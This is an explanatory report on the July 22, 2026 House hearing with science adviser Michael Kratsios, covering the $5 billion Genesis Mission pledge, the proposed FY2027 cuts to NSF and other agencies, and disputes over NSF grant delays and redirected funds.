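# The July 22, 2026 House hearing on research cuts and the $5 billion Genesis Mission pledge

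## Who questioned whom on July 22, 2026, and what was in dispute?

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, testified before the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The hearing's charter, the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), lists Kratsios as the only witness and gives the hearing's purpose as assessing the president's science budget request for fiscal year (FY) 2027. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, chaired, and Zoe Lofgren of California was the ranking member, the senior member of the Democratic minority. That morning the White House had announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. Democrats wanted to know how the pledge fitted with proposed cuts to science agencies, a fall in new research grants, and press reports that officials were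 moving money out of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the non-medical research at US universities. Republicans answered that results matter more than the amount spent. Kratsios argued that American science had slowed and needed new ways of distributing research money.

Most of the hard questions came from five Democrats. According to FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*, Lofgren asked about the White House's role in NSF funding and about the missing money, and George Whitesides of California asked why the number of grants had dropped. *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop* (Kuo, 2026), written for a federation of biology societies, reports that Bill Foster objected to merging several expert advisory committees on energy research into one. *Trump's plan for science*, a New York Times article by Flavelle and Stolberg, reports that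 Deborah Ross of North Carolina attacked a proposed rule that would let political appointees block grants. April McClain Delaney of Maryland defended the universities. Among the Republicans, Babin asked how the proposed grants rule would restore accountability, Mike Haridopolos of Florida praised the administration's funding for NASA, and Rich McCormick asked about training for biotechnology.

### The adviser and the office

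Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 after President Nixon had abolished the previous arrangement for science advice. Blevins (2023), in the Congressional Research Service study *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, lists the director's legal duties as advising the president, evaluating the federal research effort, helping the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) review the agencies' research budgets, and helping the president lead and coordinate federal research programmes, but does not list making research grants.

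OSTP also doesn't have the money for it. The administration asked for $7.965 million for the office in FY2027, the same as in the two years before, with 33 full-time positions. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for FY2026, about 1,100 times as much. The office is bigger than its payroll suggests, because other agencies and outside bodies pay for many of the people who work there. Blevins notes that a published staff list from October 2022 had 136 names. Any influence OSTP has over research spending must therefore come through the agencies that hold the money.

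Some of that influence is routine. Each year OSTP and OMB write a joint memorandum on research priorities, which agencies use to draft their budgets. OSTP advises agencies during drafting, then works with OMB to check the proposals against the president's priorities. The president, the OMB director and the cabinet make the final choices. Nobody at the hearing disputed this advisory role, but participants disagreed over whether OSTP had gone further by influencing NSF's own grant decisions and its use of money that Congress had already provided.

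Kratsios is also assistant to the president for science and technology. The Senate confirmed him as OSTP director in March 2025, but the president alone chooses his assistants, and they can give confidential advice. The assistant manages the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that coordinates research across agencies. The order that created the Genesis Mission also gives its "general leadership" to the assistant, not the OSTP director. The distinction can matter to a committee seeking answers because past administrations have claimed that Congress cannot compel a president's close advisers to testify. Several committees, and the only court to address that claim directly, have rejected it.

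Kratsios has an unusual background for the job. In Trump's first term he was US chief technology officer and acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Before that, Flavelle and Stolberg write, he worked at an investment fund run by the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. They add that he has a bachelor's degree in politics, whereas previous science advisers held doctorates. Lofgren drew on his investment background at the hearing, accusing him of running public science on a venture capital model.

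### What "cut" can mean

Federal research money passes through four stages. The president sends Congress a budget request, which has no legal force. Congress passes an appropriation, a law that provides money for a stated purpose. The agency then obligates the money, meaning it makes a binding commitment, usually by awarding a grant. Payment comes last, often over several years, as the university draws on the grant for salaries and equipment.

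NSF's recent budgets show how much the first two stages can differ. The administration sought a deep cut for FY2026, but Congress rejected it in a law passed in January 2026. For FY2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the president requested about $4.0 billion, less than half the amount in that law. At the time of the hearing, the new request had not cut anyone's funding.

When an agency cancels a grant, it withdraws a commitment that a laboratory may already have relied on to hire people. Money can also fail to arrive without a cancellation or a change in the law, because the agency has not yet awarded it. In a letter to Kratsios two weeks after the hearing, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) said NSF was 30 to 40 percent behind the previous year's pace in distributing money. A grant that is not awarded by the end of the fiscal year on September 30 is not automatically lost, because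 money in NSF's main research account stays available for two years. But a doctoral student who needs a salary in September may still go unpaid.

Lofgren combined several complaints in her prepared remarks, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities* (2026): requested cuts that Congress had turned down, grants cancelled midway, awards held for months after reviewers had approved them, and appropriated money that was "not getting out the door". Babin did not contest her figures in his opening statement, but he said Washington had "too often measured success by dollars obligated rather than by results achieved".

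Press coverage also sometimes blurred the difference between delayed and withdrawn money. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* reported that lawmakers asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants "that have been held up". The Democrats' letter quotes Lofgren asking about nearly $1 billion "being clawed back from NSF Directorates", the divisions that each fund a group of scientific fields. A held-up grant may still reach the scientist who applied for it, but money clawed back from a directorate is no longer available to its applicants.

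### How a proposal becomes an NSF grant

Much of the questioning was about who makes decisions at NSF, where the official procedure has several points at which someone can say yes or no.

NSF first publishes a notice of funding opportunity, which describes the kind of research it wants and invites proposals. A researcher submits a proposal, normally through a university. A program officer, an NSF employee who oversees a field, checks that the proposal is complete and follows the rules, and can return it without review if it isn't or doesn't.

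Outside experts then review the proposal. Applicants may suggest well-qualified reviewers and name people they would rather avoid, but the program officer chooses. All reviewers apply the two criteria in NSF's *Merit Review Process*, intellectual merit (roughly, the value to knowledge) and broader impacts (roughly, the value to society). Some write their reviews separately, while others meet as a panel to discuss a batch of proposals.

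For years NSF required at least three reviews. A staff memorandum by NSF (2025), dated December 1, lowered the minimum to two, and in rare cases one of them may come from a program officer inside the agency. The memorandum also lets program officers recommend an award based on written reviews, without a panel discussion. It attributes the changes to a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown, a smaller workforce, and the need to obligate as much of NSF's FY2026 money as possible by September 30.

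After reading the reviews, which are advisory, the program officer recommends an award or a rejection to the division director, who heads that area of NSF. If the director agrees to an award, NSF's chief science officer must also sign the recommendation. The memorandum mentions this requirement in a passage on small conference grants, but the wording, "still required for award recommendations", suggests a general rule. It links the signature to an August 2025 executive order that requires senior appointees to review discretionary grants. After the chief science officer signs, the file goes to the Division of Grants and Agreements, which issues the award and thereby obligates the money.

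The whole process can take up to six months under NSF's older guidance. *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the agency was aiming to give three quarters of applicants an answer within that time, with 65 percent of the staff it had a year earlier. It had also had no director since April 2025. In April 2026 Trump dismissed all 22 sitting members of the National Science Board, which governs NSF, and by early July he had not replaced them. Kratsios therefore referred lawmakers to an agency with an acting head and no board when he told them, more than once, to take their questions to NSF.

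### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The mission centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which the Department of Energy (DOE) is to build and run. The platform connects the supercomputers of DOE's national laboratories to federal scientific data, so that researchers can train AI models on the data and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. The order also required DOE to list at least 20 scientific challenges for the platform to address, and made Kratsios responsible for bringing in other agencies.

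The mission's best-known aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The committee's charter attributes that goal to the executive order, but the order contains no such target. The target comes from a press release that the Department of Energy issued the same day, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), and neither document explains how anyone would measure the doubling. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) later gave the aim as doubling the country's research "output". That is a looser goal, because a country can raise output just by spending more, while higher productivity means getting more from each dollar or each scientist.

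The mission had no defined budget at its launch. The order committed no funding, as McKenzie (2025) pointed out the next day in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*, and its instructions were subject to funding from Congress. However, a tax and spending law of July 2025 had already given DOE $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI, and a further $115 million had gone to its nuclear weapons agency for AI in national security. The figure announced on July 22 therefore drew much interest, and Lofgren immediately asked whether any of it was money that Congress had meant for NSF.

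### Sixteen hours

The hearing was the third event in less than a day. On the evening of Tuesday, July 21, OSTP published "Science: A New Golden Age", a report by Kratsios of more than 120 pages on how the government should reform its support for research. A memorandum from Kratsios and the OMB director, Russell Vought, on research priorities for FY2028 accompanied it. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) called the report the first comprehensive rethinking of American science policy in over 80 years and gave agencies 90 days to submit implementation plans. The Genesis Mission summit opened at 9:00 the next morning with the $5 billion announcement, and the hearing was due to begin at 10:15.

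According to Kuo, McClain Delaney and other members objected towards the end of the hearing that they had not had time to review the report and prepare questions. The Democrats wrote in their letter that the report was published sixteen hours before the hearing, which would put its release at about 6:15 the previous evening, and that the committee received no formal notice. They described the timing as part of a pattern of "obfuscation and disrespect". The dates cannot show intent, and an official with a big report to promote might well release it the day before a hearing for the publicity.

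Still, the complaint has substance, because much of Kratsios's testimony was about the report. The written testimony of Kratsios (2026) goes through the report's recommendations and then turns to the Genesis Mission. Outside the hearing's title, it never mentions the FY2027 budget request, which the committee had met to examine. The late release did little to hamper Democrats' questions about NSF's missing money or slow grants, which they had prepared from news reports, outside data and their own sources. It mattered more for questions about the report's central proposal, to favour individual scientists over established institutions. According to MeriTalk, McClain Delaney told Kratsios that those scientists depend on what universities provide on campus, and that the report was trying to change "too much, too quickly", before everyone it would affect had been heard.

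## What was in the $5 billion pledge?

The pledge that Kratsios announced at the Genesis Mission summit combined contributions from more than 15 agencies, according to the White House. It came with an expanded list of the mission's scientific problems, called the National Science and Technology Challenges. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported 20 agencies and 33 challenges, up from 26 challenges in February.

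Many of the challenges pool data and other resources that agencies already have. For example, the search for the causes of chronic disease will use the health department's long-running health studies, the Environmental Protection Agency's chemical monitoring data, NSF's biology research and DOE's computers. NASA and DOE plan to search more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. The defense department, which the administration calls the Department of War, will work with DOE's nuclear weapons agency on using AI agents to speed up the design and testing of weapon components.

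The $5 billion figure is hard to interpret. The White House listed research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities as contributions. An award pays for laboratory work, but a funding opportunity is only an invitation to apply, and taxpayers may have paid for a dataset or supercomputer years ago. The White House did not explain whether the figure includes a value for data and facilities, and it gave no breakdown by agency or year.

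Kratsios gave few new details about the pledge at the hearing. In his written testimony to the House Science Committee, he named eight agencies that were joining "DOE's ongoing efforts" and put the "total commitments" at more than $5 billion, a figure that may include spending DOE began before July. Scientific American reported that he also told the committee the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. That suggests the pledge would draw on existing agency budgets rather than a separate fund.

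### Adding up the parts

Several agencies gave their own figures that day. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, includes those that officials announced at the summit. The largest figure not included there is from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, whose *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026) reports more than $1.2 billion in funding "aligned to these challenge areas". The Department of the Interior's *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports a smaller amount.

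NSF's acting head, Brian Stone, listed a $400 million investment in automated laboratories that researchers can program remotely in *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*. NSF itself is paying $380 million of that, and the Astera Institute, a science philanthropy, is paying about $20 million.

| Agency and purpose | Amount | Years | Status in July 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE: 278 research projects | over $250 million | from FY2026, up to three years | selected, awards still under negotiation | AIP |
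| Defense: Genesis challenges | over $200 million | FY2026 | "on track" for commitment | AIP |
| Defense: Genesis challenges | over $1.3 billion | FY2027 | dependent on a future appropriation | AIP |
| NSF: 20 automated laboratories | $380 million | four years | awarded | NSF |
| NSF: scientific data systems | $83 million | not given | awarded | NSF |
| NSF: datasets for training AI | up to $100 million | proposals due November 2026 | open call | Stone |
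| NASA: all contributions | over $100 million | "next few years" | estimate, partly dependent on future appropriations | AIP |
| NIH: biomedical challenges | over $1.2 billion | FY2026 and FY2027 | partly obligated, partly planned | NIH |
| Interior: data and research | about $110 million | FY2025 and FY2026 | existing budgets | Department of the Interior |
| **Total** | **about $3.7 billion** | | | |

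DOE, the Defense Department, NSF and NASA account for about $2.4 billion of the $5 billion. NIH and Interior add $1.3 billion, and about $1.3 billion more remains unexplained.

Some of the gap is probably rounding, since most of the agencies gave their figures as "more than" or "over". Other spending could fill much of the rest. Interior reported about $405 million for ongoing research and data collection, on top of its $110 million. DOE announced more than $320 million in Genesis awards in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, said at the summit that more awards would follow in the fall, and the larger ones later came to $159 million. Including all three amounts would bring the known parts to about $4.6 billion, but the White House has not confirmed that it counted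 any of them.

It is easier to find what the remaining agencies will work on than how much they will contribute. The agriculture department expected to launch a challenge on crop data later in the year, according to RFD-TV's *USDA* (2026). Homeland Security will work on software security and the early detection of biological threats, as Intelligence Community News' *DHS S&T announces new Genesis Mission challenges* reported. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced on August 4 that it had joined the mission through an agreement with DOE and would contribute through two AI centers it runs with the nonprofit MITRE Corporation. The centers add little to the $5 billion total. King & Spalding's *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance U.S. Manufacturing Productivity* (2026) puts their cost at $20 million, which NIST had announced the previous December.

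More than a third of the money in the table still needed approval from Congress. The defense department's $1.3 billion for FY2027 depended on a law that had not passed, and AIP reported that that year's spending bills had made little public progress in the weeks before the hearing. The true share is higher because NIH combined money it had already obligated with money it planned to spend in FY2027. It is also unclear what most of the defense money is for. Mark Skinner (2026), writing for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, describes the department's main project as a computing system for biosecurity, developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its projected cost in FY2027 is $150 million, about a ninth of the department's figure for that year.

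### The 278 energy projects

The 278 projects that received DOE research awards account for only about a twentieth of the $5 billion, but some reports attributed the whole sum to them. Skinner wrote that the projects were "sharing up to $5 billion", and the summary at the top of The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* also describes the pledge as funding them.

Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) pointed out that DOE published no total for the awards. AIP put the largest award, $60 million, at about a fifth of the total, which implies roughly $300 million. This is close to the $293 million DOE offered when it called for applications in March.

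The total can also be estimated from the size of the grants. The Department of Energy offered Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months' work, and larger Phase II awards for three-year projects. Penn State, a partner in the $60 million project, called it the first Phase II award, so the other 277 were presumably Phase I. Those would cost between $139 million and $208 million. Adding the $60 million award gives a total of between $199 million and $268 million, which is consistent with Gil's figure of over $250 million. If the 278 projects shared $5 billion, they would average $18 million each, 24 times the maximum Phase I award.

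The $60 million goes to Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory. According to Nuclear News, the project aims to halve both the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one. The team will use AI in design, licensing, manufacturing, construction and operation, with people involved in decisions. The Next Web reports that the team has raised more than $200 million in cost sharing from industry and $30 million in private capital. The award is four times the $15 million maximum DOE set for Phase II when it opened the competition.

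Universities lead 168 of the first Genesis Mission projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes the pledge as part of a push to move research money from institutions such as universities to individual researchers. The first awards show little of that shift, since universities and national laboratories lead 92 percent of them.

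Companies are more prominent as partners. DOE counted 157 companies among the participants, compared with 142 universities. A likely reason, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, is that applicants more or less had to include an industry collaborator, which had to sign a binding letter of commitment.

Dahlkamp reports more than 5,000 applications, so at most about one in 18 succeeded. The successful teams still had no guarantee of money on July 22, because DOE had said in a notice that selection "is not a commitment" to provide funding and that the department could still withdraw during negotiations.

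### Contributions from outside government

At the same summit, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, which brings together DOE's laboratories and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. This support is separate from the $5 billion, which the White House described as federal.

Much of it also comes as services rather than cash. DOE's list includes computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services and scientific expertise as well as direct funding. AIP reported that Google promised $40 million in AI tokens (units of model use) and cloud credits. IBM will provide up to $50 million in access to its quantum computers over five years, according to GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*, and will also lead one of the DOE projects. Companies can value donated services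 at the price they charge customers, which may be well above what the services cost to provide, so the $800 million is not directly comparable with grant money.

GovConWire also mentions a $1 billion partnership between DOE and Japan, launched in June, which made Japan the mission's first foreign participant. Any American share would be federal money and could conceivably be part of the unexplained $1.3 billion, though the White House did not mention the partnership in July.

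### How much of it was new?

Strategic Partnerships' *White House commits $5B to AI-driven Genesis Mission* called the pledge "more than $5 billion in new funding". The White House had not called the money new, and the agencies' statements suggest that much of it was not.

Interior's figure covers FY2025, which ended almost two months before Trump created the Genesis Mission. NIH presented its $1.2 billion as investment it was already making in areas that match the challenges, and said new Genesis funding opportunities were "to be announced soon". NSF's automated laboratories carry out a priority in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which also predates the mission. NSF also issued a letter encouraging researchers to align their proposals to its existing programs with the mission's goals, which could change what scientists study without increasing NSF's budget.

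The pattern exists because the mission began with an executive order, which cannot itself provide funding, as Sokhansanj and Arnold noted in their commentary on the order. Agencies can label money they already have as Genesis Mission funding, but only Congress can give them more.

An agency can count existing money toward the pledge in two ways. It can relabel work it was already going to fund, in which case nobody loses a grant but the pledge adds nothing to research. Or it can redirect money from other work to AI projects, which adds to AI research but takes funding from the other work. The NIH funds look mostly like relabelling, at least for the part NIH had already obligated.

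Lockwood thinks DOE did both. Its December package included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion research facility, both of which are older than the mission. He believes DOE funded the $293 million competition by taking money from its program offices' research budgets, relabelling it as Genesis funding and making the offices compete to get it back. He cites no budget document for this, so it is an informed outsider's reading. insideHPC reports that the December awards drew partly on new money from the 2025 tax law, so his broader suggestion that DOE was committing no new resources goes too far for those awards.

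The defense department's contribution, which would grow more than sixfold from FY2026 to FY2027, is the most likely to include new money. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the department's research, said it was "scaling investments across AI, quantum computing, and biotechnology". But the amount credited to Genesis could also rise because the department counted more of its existing programs, and without a list of the programs counted, outsiders can't tell growth from relabelling. There is a separate dispute over whether officials also took money from NSF that Congress had meant for other research.

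### Awards since July

On October 8, 2026, the Department of Energy announced 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million, an average of about $13 million each, and six more Phase I projects. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects, one more than the combined count from the July and October announcements. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a computer replica of SPARC, its experimental fusion machine, to simulate and improve how the machine operates. A team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train AI models that could help engineer hardier crops.

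With these awards, DOE's selections since July exceed $400 million, well over the $293 million it had offered in March. Later budgets may cover some of the difference, because Phase II projects run for three years. According to its grants notice, *The Genesis Mission*, DOE also plans a second competition in FY2027, and teams with Phase I awards can apply for the larger grants.

DOE made other science announcements that day, including $96 million for early-career researchers and a graduate fellowship program, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). The White House held its own summit, named after Kratsios's report, and announced the results in *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). No breakdown of the July figure by agency appears to have followed.

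In November, a year after the mission's launch, Gil said he had spent months making the case to Congress for additional funding (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He also rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). His appeal suggests that the July pledge had not met the mission's need for new appropriations.

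## How deep were the research cuts proposed for 2027?

In April 2026, less than four months before the $5 billion pledge was announced, the administration asked Congress to cut several of the agencies that would contribute to it. NSF would take the largest percentage cut. Its budget would fall 54.7 percent, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, according to the House Science Committee's charter. The table's other figures come from AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists, except for NSF's FY2026 request, which can be calculated from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

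| Agency or programme (billions of dollars) | FY2026 request | FY2026 law | FY2027 request | Change from FY2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | about 3.9 | 8.75 | 3.96 | −54.7% |
| NASA science | 3.91 | 7.25 | 3.89 | −46.3% |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | 4.80 | 6.17 | 4.46 | −27.8% |
| DOE Office of Science | 7.09 | 8.40 | 7.14 | −15.0% |

Three of the four FY2027 requests were within 2 percent of the amounts Congress rejected in January, and the NOAA request was lower. Eos, AGU's magazine, reported a 42 percent cut to NASA science, but the dollar figures work out to a 46 percent cut. The Office of Science, which pays for much of DOE's basic research, would shrink while the department's total budget grew by 9.8 percent. Within the National Institutes of Health, AGU tracks only the environmental health institute and lists no requested amount for it.

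NSF estimated that the cut would lower the share of proposals that win funding from 18 percent to 7 percent. In 2021, Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, had already told Congress that the agency was funding only half of the proposals that deserved support. McKenzie (2026), in *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*, reports planned cuts of 67 percent to mathematics and physical sciences and 58 percent to geosciences, and the loss of most of NSF's social and behavioural science funding. Only the account that pays for NSF's staff and operations was due to grow, by 1.3 percent.

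The administration also asked for $900 million outside the normal budget to build an Antarctic research ship. Counting that money would reduce NSF's cut to about 44 percent, but none of it would go to research grants.

### One-time money at NIST

A large percentage cut can partly reflect money that was always going to run out, as it does at NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards for industry. The administration requested $853.9 million for NIST, down 53.8 percent from $1,847.1 million, a cut that looks almost as severe as NSF's.

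But the FY2026 total included $663.2 million for one-time projects that members of Congress had added, $405.3 million of it in the research account and $257.9 million for construction. Without those projects, NIST had $1,183.9 million, and the request would cut that by $330 million, or 28 percent. Compared with the $1,156.9 million NIST received in FY2025, the request would be a 26 percent cut.

More than half of the remaining $330 million would come from closing the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million network of centers that help small and medium-sized manufacturers improve their production. The centers, which already raise matching funds from states and customers, would have to support themselves entirely. About $115 million more would come from NIST's research account and $40 million from construction and repairs, leaving $88 million a year for buildings. McKenzie notes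 that a 2023 National Academies report put the need at around $500 million a year for at least 12 years.

The choice of baseline affects press reports too. McKenzie describes the House's proposal of around $1 billion for NIST as a $160 million cut, which leaves the one-time projects out of the FY2026 baseline. Against the full FY2026 amount, the cut is more than $800 million. The charter identifies no comparable one-time money at NSF, so there is no similar reason to discount the 54.7 percent cut there.

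### Where AI stood in the request

Kratsios (2026) said in *Statement before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* that the pledge aimed to produce "the premier AI for science ecosystem". The request did propose increasing AI funding at NIST, from $56 million to $73 million. Nearly all the increase would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security risks. The center's budget would reach $27 million, and NIST's AI work would gain 34 staff positions.

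Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked at the hearing whether the center had enough money. GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science* reports that Kratsios said the center's evaluation work would benefit from more resources, because the government has trouble recruiting AI experts. AIP reported the following week that the center's director had resigned three months after his appointment.

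Testing AI models is useful, but it isn't the same as helping chemists or astronomers use them. NSF's AI funding is closer to the pledge's aim. The administration requested $655.2 million for it, less than NSF had planned to spend in FY2025. NSF gave no FY2026 figure for comparison. AI would still make up about a sixth of NSF's much smaller budget, so the administration may well have protected it relative to other fields.

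In his opening statement, published by the House Science Committee, Babin said the budget directed money toward AI, quantum technology, advanced manufacturing, nuclear technology and biotechnology. But funding for these fields would mostly fall at NIST and NSF, the two agencies that the charter examines in detail. NIST's quantum funding would fall by $28 million, to $62 million, and its biotechnology funding by $19 million, to $38 million. NSF would spend less than its FY2025 plan on AI, quantum science, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing. Babin's description fits better if he meant that these fields would get a larger share of the remaining money.

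The request would cut NSF's budget by $4.8 billion in a single year, almost as much as the $5 billion that all the agencies together had pledged to the Genesis Mission over several years. Even if all the money were new, the pledge could not make up for the cut, and it covered a much narrower range of research.

### Results or spending?

Scientific American paraphrased Kratsios as saying that overall federal research funding was set to decline in 2027. The president had requested this decline, but Congress had not agreed to it. GovCIO Media reported that Kratsios described the FY2027 priorities as a way to modernise how the government funds research rather than simply spend more. When McClain Delaney raised the costs to universities, he replied, according to Kuo, that discovery had slowed even as government funding grew.

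He had made the case more fully in an earlier speech at the National Academy of Sciences, where he said that "more money has not meant more scientific discovery," according to The Dallas Express. His main example was medicine, where he said research budgets had soared since the 1990s while approvals of new drugs had stayed flat or fallen. Babin argued similarly at the hearing, saying that "funding alone is not a measurement of success" and that the real question was whether the money produced results.

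Babin's principle is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't by itself support a cut. If each discovery costs more than it used to, a smaller budget will buy fewer of them unless reforms make research much more productive. NSF would need to get about 2.2 times as much from each dollar to produce the same results with $3.96 billion as with $8.75 billion. DOE hopes the Genesis Mission will double research productivity within a decade, but even that would not quite be enough, and the cut would take effect in the first year. Babin also treated spending as a sign of seriousness when he said China had made AI a national priority and was "spending accordingly".

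Lofgren replied that the results Republicans wanted depend on research that only governments will fund at scale. "There is no Silicon Valley without fundamental research," she said in her prepared remarks. She cited figures from the Association of American Universities showing that major research universities had accepted 15 percent fewer PhD applicants for fall 2026 than a year earlier, including 13 percent fewer Americans. These figures don't show how much of the drop was due to federal funding, and they can't reflect FY2027 cuts that Congress had not made. The loss of a class of doctoral students may not show up in discoveries for ten years or more, which makes it difficult to judge science by its results.

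According to Kuo, other Democrats doubted that the proposed budgets would adequately support NIH, NSF and DOE's Office of Science. Kratsios probably added to their doubts when Whitesides pressed him on slow grantmaking. He answered that the administration wanted to make sure NSF's selections were in line with the president's budget, FedScoop reports. He may have meant only the budget's research priorities. If he meant its funding amounts, the FY2026 request was already out of date, because Congress had replaced it with a law that gave NSF more than twice as much.

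### Lofgren's $3 billion

Lofgren also got some of her budget history wrong. Her prepared remarks say that "the President" requested a $3 billion cut to NSF in both FY2025 and FY2026, and that Congress refused and kept funding close to its FY2024 level.

She understated the cut proposed for FY2026. The Congressional Research Service reports that a Senate bill giving NSF $9.0 billion was $5.1 billion above Trump's request, so he requested about $3.9 billion. That was more than $5 billion below the $9.06 billion NSF received for FY2025.

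The FY2025 claim is also wrong. President Biden made the request for that fiscal year, which began in October 2024, and he asked for an increase. Lofgren may have been thinking of Trump's requests for FY2026 and FY2027, but he proposed cutting around $5 billion in each, not $3 billion.

Her description of what Congress did was more accurate. The $8.75 billion for FY2026 was 3.4 percent less than the FY2025 amount. Trump had also cancelled $234 million in FY2025 money that Congress had designated as emergency funding for research facilities.

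### What Congress did

Congress treated other science agencies similarly for FY2026. Scientific American's *Congress Proposes Strong Science Funding for 2026* reported that NASA's science missions would lose 1.1 percent instead of the 47 percent the administration wanted, although the long-delayed mission to bring rock samples back from Mars would end. The Office of Science received slightly more than the year before. The bills before Congress in January provided $188.3 billion for research across the government, according to an American Association for the Advancement of Science analysis cited by Higher Ed Dive. That total was 21.3 percent more than the request but 3.6 percent less than in FY2025.

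The House acted first on FY2027 and moved further toward the president's position. In May its Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion for NSF, a 20 percent cut, and about $6 billion for NASA science, while keeping NASA's total budget flat. NOAA would lose about 5 percent. The research cuts proposed by the committee's Republicans were much smaller than those Trump had requested.

The Senate Appropriations Committee waited until November 12, after the midterm elections, to publish its draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The draft gives NSF $8.8 billion, NOAA $6.2 billion and NIST $1.1 billion. *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026) puts the draft's funding for NASA science at $7.43 billion, slightly more than in FY2026. Republicans lead both the House and Senate committees, whose NSF figures differ by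 $1.8 billion. When Smith wrote, the full House had not voted on its bill, and the Senate committee had not scheduled a meeting on its draft.

A stopgap law kept the government funded at FY2026 levels. The House narrowly passed a first version on July 21, the day before the hearing, and accepted the Senate's rewrite on September 1 by 370 votes to 48. One of the Senate's changes barred OMB from putting the proposed grant rule into effect while the stopgap lasts (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

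The stopgap was due to expire on December 11. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported on November 30 that Congress had not finished the annual spending bills and would most likely pass another temporary extension. The White House reportedly suggested March 31 as the new end date, while some Democrats preferred February. So in early December, none of the cuts requested for FY2027 had become law. But NSF had finished FY2026 with $1 billion unspent, according to AIP's *THE WEEK OF OCT 5, 2026* (2026).

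## Was science foundation money being moved to White House projects?

At the hearing, Lofgren asked Kratsios whether the White House had a say in which proposals NSF funded, and he said it did not. She then asked three questions at once about money, which House Science Committee Democrats quoted in their August letter. Where was the nearly $1 billion "being clawed back" from NSF's directorates? What was the reported $1.5 billion project that Nature had called a "brainchild of the White House OSTP"? And was any of the $5 billion announced that morning coming from money Congress had given to NSF?

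"I'm not familiar with those details, I would refer you to NSF," Kratsios answered. Because she had asked three things together, it is unclear which details he meant. He then said the country should be "more deliberative and specific about trying to tackle grand challenges". According to FedScoop, he added that only the government could gather the resources for scientific projects on that scale. Lofgren replied that the committee did not object to all such projects, mentioning its bipartisan support for quantum research and fusion, but said she was worried about the wider scientific enterprise.

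*House and Senate Committees Hold Hearings on the State of American Science*, written for COSSA, an association of social science organisations, reports the same reply to the question about the Genesis Mission. In Scientific American's account, Kratsios wanted NSF to be "more deliberative". The magazine describes the missing $1 billion as held-up grants, which may be closer to Lofgren's description than it seems, because a unit that loses part of its budget also has to hold back grants it was about to make.

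Some of the $5 billion Lofgren asked about had to come from money Congress appropriated to NSF, because NSF was one of the agencies contributing to the pledge. It was much harder to say whether the pledge included the money missing from the directorates.

### The evidence before the hearing

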